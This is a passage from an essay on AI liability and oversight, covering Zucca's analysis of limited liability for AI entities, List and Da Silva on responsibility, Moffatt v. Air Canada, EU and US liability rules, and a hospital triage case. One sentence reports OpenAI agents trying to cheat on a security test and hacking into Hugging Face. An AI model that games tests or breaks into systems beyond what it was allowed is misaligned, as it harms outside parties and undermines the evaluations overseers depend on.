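Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. They admit they have not worked out how to stop companies from paying someone to pose as this person. Prosecutors could imprison a figurehead who signed whatever the AI produced, but the company would still have no human in control.

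### Who pays when the money runs out?

Even if fines work, victims still need compensation. *From Slaves to Synths?* gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. Its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, but a car with no assets could not compensate the victim. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in a post by Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when the people involved would still have enough reason to prevent harm.

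Suppose an owner has $5 million and uses an AI model for 100 separate jobs. The owner could put all the jobs in one company, or create 100 AI entities, each with one job and $50,000. Any job may go wrong and cause $1 million of harm. The table shows how much the victims can recover in total.

| Arrangement | One job goes wrong ($1 million of harm) | All the jobs go wrong ($100 million of harm) |
|---|---|---|
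| One company with $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 100 entities with $50,000 each | $50,000 | $5 million |

Splitting the business costs the victim of a single accident $950,000, although the owner has as much money as before. Human owners do this too. In 1966 New York's highest court heard a case against a shareholder in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, after one of the cabs hit a pedestrian. It ruled that the arrangement alone did not make the shareholder personally liable. Courts can ignore the separation between a company and its owners in cases of fraud or injustice, but they do so reluctantly. AI entities make the problem worse because they cost almost nothing to create. Requiring each entity to hold a certain amount of capital does not help much if the owner can choose how much business to put in each.

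The right-hand column shows the separate problem of jobs that all fail at once because they use the same model. Suppose each job has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year. If the accidents are independent, there is one a year on average, and a single company with $5 million could pay for all of them in almost every year. But suppose all 100 jobs use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a defect in it makes them all fail. The expected harm is still $1 million a year, but it comes as $100 million in one year, and the victims recover just 5% of it even if the owner has only one company.

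This also affects how careful people are. Suppose the model's developer could remove the defect for $600,000 a year. Society would benefit, because the fix would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year. But the owner can lose at most $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000 a year, and so has no reason to pay for the fix. If the law made the developer bear 5% of the $95 million the owner could not pay, the developer's expected loss would be only $47,500 a year. Zucca chose 5% for comparison because it is the minimum share lenders must keep when they bundle loans and sell them to investors. According to Zucca, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss the entities cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

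Capital rules may not cover a shared defect. Insurance regulation can require a firm to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the chance of a shared defect were 0.4% a year instead of 1%, the firm could meet this requirement without holding any capital for the defect, although the expected harm would still be $400,000 a year.

Zucca accepts that AI entities could have limited liability if the law added together the liabilities of all the entities under one owner's control, and made developers pay for defects in their models and hold capital to cover them. In the example, adding up the liabilities would restore the $1 million to the victim of a single accident, but it would not address the shared defect, so the developer has to be liable too.

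### What the corporate precedent proves

A legislature can create a legal person that feels nothing, as it does with companies, so a lack of consciousness does not legally prevent AI systems from being made legal persons. But the precedent does not show that creating such persons is a good idea. People defend corporate personhood as useful because it lets strangers pool their savings and lets a business survive its founders. If a company's rights must rest on human interests, as List and Pettit hold, AI personhood would likewise have to give people something they could not get more safely in another way.

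An AI system probably should not be a legal person for the purposes of ordinary commerce. *From Slaves to Synths?* argues that AI can take part in trade without becoming a new kind of person, and an AI agent can already buy and sell on behalf of a company. The case for personhood is stronger when a system has no owner, because the people it harms may have no one else to sue. Even then, it would be safer to require an owner before the system starts work, and to let courts seize the assets of any system that operates without one.

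The corporate precedent is also weakest for the companies that Hoel and Aguirre fear, those with no human in control. Lawmakers came to tolerate fictional persons when people ran them, and those people could object to a decision or go to prison for it. A company without such people would have the same formal rights but much less to keep it in check.

Making an AI system a legal person would not settle whether it is morally responsible. If a legislature gave the hospital robot that status, the patient's family could sue it, and might be paid if it held enough money or insurance, but the robot would be no better able to judge that the overdose was wrong.

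## What does each view imply for liability and oversight?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. Nobody has shown that such a system can make moral judgments, but some patients will die if it ranks them badly. A regulator has to decide whether to allow it, who will pay for its mistakes, and what its human overseers must be able to do.

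### A licence for machines that make decisions

List proposes that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself meets his three conditions for fitness to be held responsible, or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for what it does. He wants to prevent people from handing risky decisions to a machine and then escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it". The regulator could also demand assets, guarantees or insurance, so that there is money to pay victims. List would license powerful companies in much the same way, requiring them to show that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible.

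An agent can be fit to be held responsible and still be unsafe. Surgeons are responsible for their mistakes, but some of them make more mistakes than a machine would. A regulator would therefore have to test the triage system's accuracy whether or not it was a moral agent. List wants AI systems to have moral agency as well, because designers cannot anticipate every situation. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into a parked vehicle, and it needs some way to judge cases that nobody programmed it for.

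In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva objects to both of List's options. He first argues that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding. It may be technically impossible, and meanwhile patients would lose the benefit of systems that diagnose better than doctors but have no moral judgment. Doctors already injure and misdiagnose many patients. Regulators can check a system's performance and take it off the market without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

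This objection alone does not defeat the proposal, because a hospital that cannot show that its system is a moral agent can still take the other option, which is to make somebody fully responsible. Da Silva's second objection is that this option is unfair. A responsibility gap exists only when nobody is fully responsible, so anyone assigned full responsibility gets more than they deserve. List himself denies that we should call a hurricane responsible just to avoid a gap, and Da Silva thinks we should be equally reluctant to hold a human being responsible for that reason.

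Da Silva adds that companies have natural candidates for this role, because some of their members have agreed to answer for them, but AI systems do not. A programmer may have no contact with a learning system after its sale, and a hospital using it may not notice every change in it. The most plausible arrangement he can think of is that whoever answers for a company also answers for its AI. That would be an ordinary rule of corporate responsibility and would not require a theory of machine agency.

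Da Silva is right if responsibility here means blame, because nobody can become guilty of a future mistake by signing a form. But people can agree to pay for harm they did not culpably cause, as insurers do. Charging the manufacturer of the triage system for the harm it does is not obviously unfair, provided the manufacturer knew the rule when it chose to sell the system. The manufacturer profits from each sale, can include the expected cost in the price, and is better able than anyone else to change the system. Da Silva also doubts that strict liability already applies anywhere to harm on the scale of a mistaken military strike. But many countries hold the operators of nuclear power stations strictly liable, usually up to a limit.

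List should therefore speak of transferring liability rather than responsibility. Da Silva would then be right that the transfer rests on norms that already apply to companies, but the licence would still be useful because it would establish who pays before the system is used on patients. Without it, a court would have to work out who is liable after somebody has died.

Da Silva's alternative for medicine is a no-fault insurance fund, which would compensate every victim without making anybody liable. How well this works depends on how the fund is financed. If every manufacturer contributed the same amount, none would save money by making its systems safer. If contributions rose with the harm each manufacturer's systems caused, the fund would be close to strict liability with compulsory insurance.

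### What each remedy assumes about the machine

Strict liability does not require a product to be an agent. A food producer pays for harm from a contaminated batch, and the manufacturer of an AI system could pay for a bad ranking on the same basis. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat developing and releasing the most advanced AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously, or had understood or intended what it did. Someone who thinks that AI systems could be responsible in principle can accept this rule, because a system's responsibility would not reduce its developer's duty to pay.

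Vicarious liability assumes more, because an employer pays only for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, and a machine without moral judgment might seem incapable of a wrong. A referee whose comments List prints suggests a way around this. The law of negligence compares people's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they were able to understand. A court could therefore find that the triage system had acted unreasonably while serving the hospital's purposes, and make the hospital pay. The system would have to act somewhat like an intentional agent, but it would not have to be a moral agent.

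*Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the American law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. That law limits liability to foreseeable harm, and the article questions whether the limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. A company might escape liability just because it did not expect what its system did. A court could avoid this by asking only whether the company could foresee the general kind of harm, as the zookeeper could with her tiger. The article also discusses holding AI agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. But developers might then stop making specialised agents, and a hospital might end up using a general chatbot not designed for emergencies.

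Dogs are a simpler model, since owners often pay for bites although nobody thinks the dog is guilty. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them. Low-risk chatbots with clear owners are Pomeranians. A system that prioritises emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation and has an owner who can be liable. Open models that thousands of people copy and modify are foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves. The comparison works well for the triage system, which, like a dog, acts without moral judgment and has an owner. It helps less with wolves, since their victims have no owner to sue. In that situation, Leibo and colleagues would let courts act against the AI system itself.

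Compulsory insurance needs no assumption about agency either, but insurers must be able to estimate the risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers are withdrawing from AI and proposes ways to build up the market. If no insurer will cover a system, a law that requires insurance amounts to a ban. That may be the right result for a very dangerous system, but insurers might also refuse to cover a safe system because they have too little data to set a price.

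A decision recorder helps investigators find out what happened, though it does not make anybody liable. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record what a robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. List supports the idea. Its only assumption is that investigators can interpret the record. An aircraft's altitude is easier to interpret than a language model's written reasoning, which often leaves out what changed the model's answer. The triage system's recorder should therefore keep the patient's data and the exact version of the software as well as any explanation, so that investigators can run the case again with one fact changed.

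### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for the flights and applied within a week. The airline refused to refund the difference, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

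In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

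Air Canada would not have gained much even if the chatbot had been an agent, because it would normally have been liable if a member of staff had given Moffatt the same wrong answer. Rivers therefore did not need to decide whether a chatbot could be an agent, so the case is weak evidence about machine agency.

Rivers found the airline negligent rather than strictly liable. Negligence was easy to find because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence against negligence, but under strict liability it would have had to pay anyway.

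### Rules and proposals in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it was not at fault. Courts can consider a system's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either one once the injured person shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

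None of this requires a view about whether AI systems are agents. The directive also leaves some victims out. It covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but excludes purely financial losses like Moffatt's. It applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it may not cover harm that a model does to outsiders during an internal test. It is also mainly about manufacturers, so a patient who thinks the hospital used the triage system carelessly has to rely on national law.

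The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims about fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Jahangir reports that incidents involving AI agents have led to new calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring the rules back.

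Americans are debating similar ideas. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines an AI system as a "covered product". In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Another bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration also favours using legal liability to enforce AI safety, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts disputes over who will pay.

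Hawley and Murphy's bill includes both civil and criminal liability. Criminal liability is harder to justify without fault, because a conviction normally implies that the developer did something wrong, while an order to pay compensation need not. If an agent hacked a website in a way its careful developer could not have foreseen, convicting the developer would be unfair for the reason Da Silva gives.

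Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of a more comprehensive proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Farrar describes an incident of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not intended this, but that would be no defence under such a rule. The rule leaves open whether the agents had intentions of their own.

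Under the same draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and a federal agency could require the companies to keep specified levels of meaningful human oversight. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), violations would carry civil penalties, and states could pass stronger laws.

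### Safety teams and outside auditors

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

An AI company's safety team does some of the same work as a compliance department. It can make the company fitter to be held responsible, because a company that knows about a danger cannot plead ignorance. But knowledge inside the company is not enough, as Rio Tinto's failure at Juukan Gorge showed. The safety team also needs the authority to delay a release and a way to reach the directors when a manager refuses.

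Outside auditors instead tell other people whether the company's account of itself is true. The law requires large companies to have their financial accounts audited, but the Accord is voluntary. Two weeks before companies signed it, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies argued in a letter to Senate leaders that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent (ARI 2026). An auditor who depends on the company for access and fees has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they at least work to standards that their clients did not write.

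### One mistake, four views

A woman comes to the hospital with nausea and jaw pain. The triage system ranks her as not urgent, and after three hours in the waiting room she dies of a heart attack that a good triage nurse would have suspected. A recent update had made the system worse at recognising heart attacks in women. The manufacturer had checked only the system's average accuracy, and the hospital had installed the update without checking it. Three other hospitals had reported similar cases, but each report went to a different office at the manufacturer, and nobody there connected them. A nurse at the hospital had clicked "confirm" on the woman's ranking, as she did for every patient.

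| View | Who is blamed | Who pays | What an overseer must know and be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans are responsible | Individuals, each for their own carelessness | The manufacturer or hospital, as a legal arrangement | Know enough to recognise a bad ranking, and be able to overrule it. Each important decision needs a named person |
| Humans and firms are responsible | Individuals, and any firm whose procedures failed | The same firms, sometimes because they are at fault | Be able to report problems to people in the firm who can change the system |
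| Firms are responsible, and AI systems could be | The same people and firms, and the system if it meets the conditions | The same firms, or the system if it has assets and no owner | Also be able to test whether the system responds to moral reasons, and overrule it when it does not |
| Nothing without experience is responsible | Individuals only, unless a firm counts because its members have experiences | The manufacturer or hospital, as a legal arrangement | Supply the moral understanding that the system lacks, and be able to stop it |

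An individualist will look for careless people. Whoever planned the manufacturer's tests should have thought to check the results for men and women separately, and a hospital manager should have asked what the update changed. The employees who received the reports did little wrong, because each saw only one case. If those are all the facts, several people deserve some blame, but perhaps nobody deserves much.

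Someone who accepts corporate responsibility can blame the manufacturer itself for its handling of the reports. It had all three reports and could have set up a procedure for comparing them. Not doing so was a serious failure, even if no single employee committed it.

List would also ask whether the triage system could judge that its ranking was wrong and act on that judgment. Nothing in the case suggests that it could. So he would reach the same verdict as someone who blames only people and companies, although he could judge a future system differently. Defenders of the consciousness requirement would not blame the system unless it had experiences, however well it reasoned. They may not blame the manufacturer either, unless its employees' experiences satisfy the requirement.

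The views differ much less about who should pay. An individualist can support making the manufacturer compensate the woman's family, because a company can be legally required to pay without being blamed. All four views are therefore compatible with strict product liability, so legislators can adopt it without settling which view is right. The disagreement is harder to avoid when deciding whom to convict or who owes the family an admission of fault.

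### How an overseer becomes a scapegoat

The hospital's managers might say the nurse is responsible, since her name is on the ranking. Whether they would be right depends on what she could have done about it.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, resist the tendency to trust them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include enough time to do the work, although that could count as support.

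The nurse lacks time most of all. The hospital bought the system to save work, so she has only a few seconds for each case, like the lender's employee with 2,000 loans to approve. She also lacks information. Her screen shows the ranking but not the reasons for it, and nobody told her that the update had changed how the system handles women. Perhaps she lacks authority too, because she needs a doctor's permission to change a ranking and the doctors are busy.

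List's three conditions explain why it would be unfair to blame her for the death. She is a moral agent, but she lacked the information needed to meet the knowledge condition, and without time or authority she had little control. The system had the patient's data and controlled the ranking, but it could not make a moral judgment. The hospital had therefore set up a process in which neither she nor the system met all three conditions.

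The nurse is still convenient to blame. She was the last person to handle the decision, and the log records her click but not the meeting where managers decided how many patients one nurse could check. Replacing her is also cheaper than replacing the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a technical system the way the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Sparrow made a similar complaint about officers who take the blame for weapons they cannot control.

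More time would help the nurse with individual patients, but it might not reveal what was wrong with the update, because a delay for one woman looks like an ordinary mistake. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the rankings of many men and women. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for AI agents that act continuously in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. One of their examples is a secretary agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. An owner who approves every message might as well write them herself, but if she only reviews the agent's work from time to time, she may discover a breach of confidence long after it happened.

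They propose that people should also do part of the oversight before the agent acts. The owner sets rules, values and limits, and specifies when the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads the logs and revises the rules. In the hospital, managers could require equal accuracy for men and women, have the system send every patient with chest or jaw pain to a nurse, and compare the results each week.

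Baum and colleagues take one of their standards from a theory of meaningful human control, which requires a system to track the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The reasons can be immediate, such as a patient's falling blood pressure, or more general, such as the hospital's commitment to treat women as well as men. The triage system could respond correctly to every blood pressure reading and still fail to track that commitment. The theory also requires that at least one person understands the system and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it, and a nurse who sees only rankings doesn't meet that requirement.

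On their account, whoever sets the rules owes others an explanation when something goes wrong, even if nobody was at fault, because the rule-setter had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. It resembles strict liability, except that the person owes an explanation instead of money. It gives the woman's family somebody to question without assuming that person is guilty. It applies to the managers who set the rules and approved the update, not to a nurse who had no say in either.

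The nurse could fairly be blamed if she had the time to examine the woman, could see why the system had ranked her so low, had the authority to move her up, and still clicked "confirm" without looking. If the hospital gives the nurse no such time, explanation or authority, her click shields its managers from blame without protecting patients.
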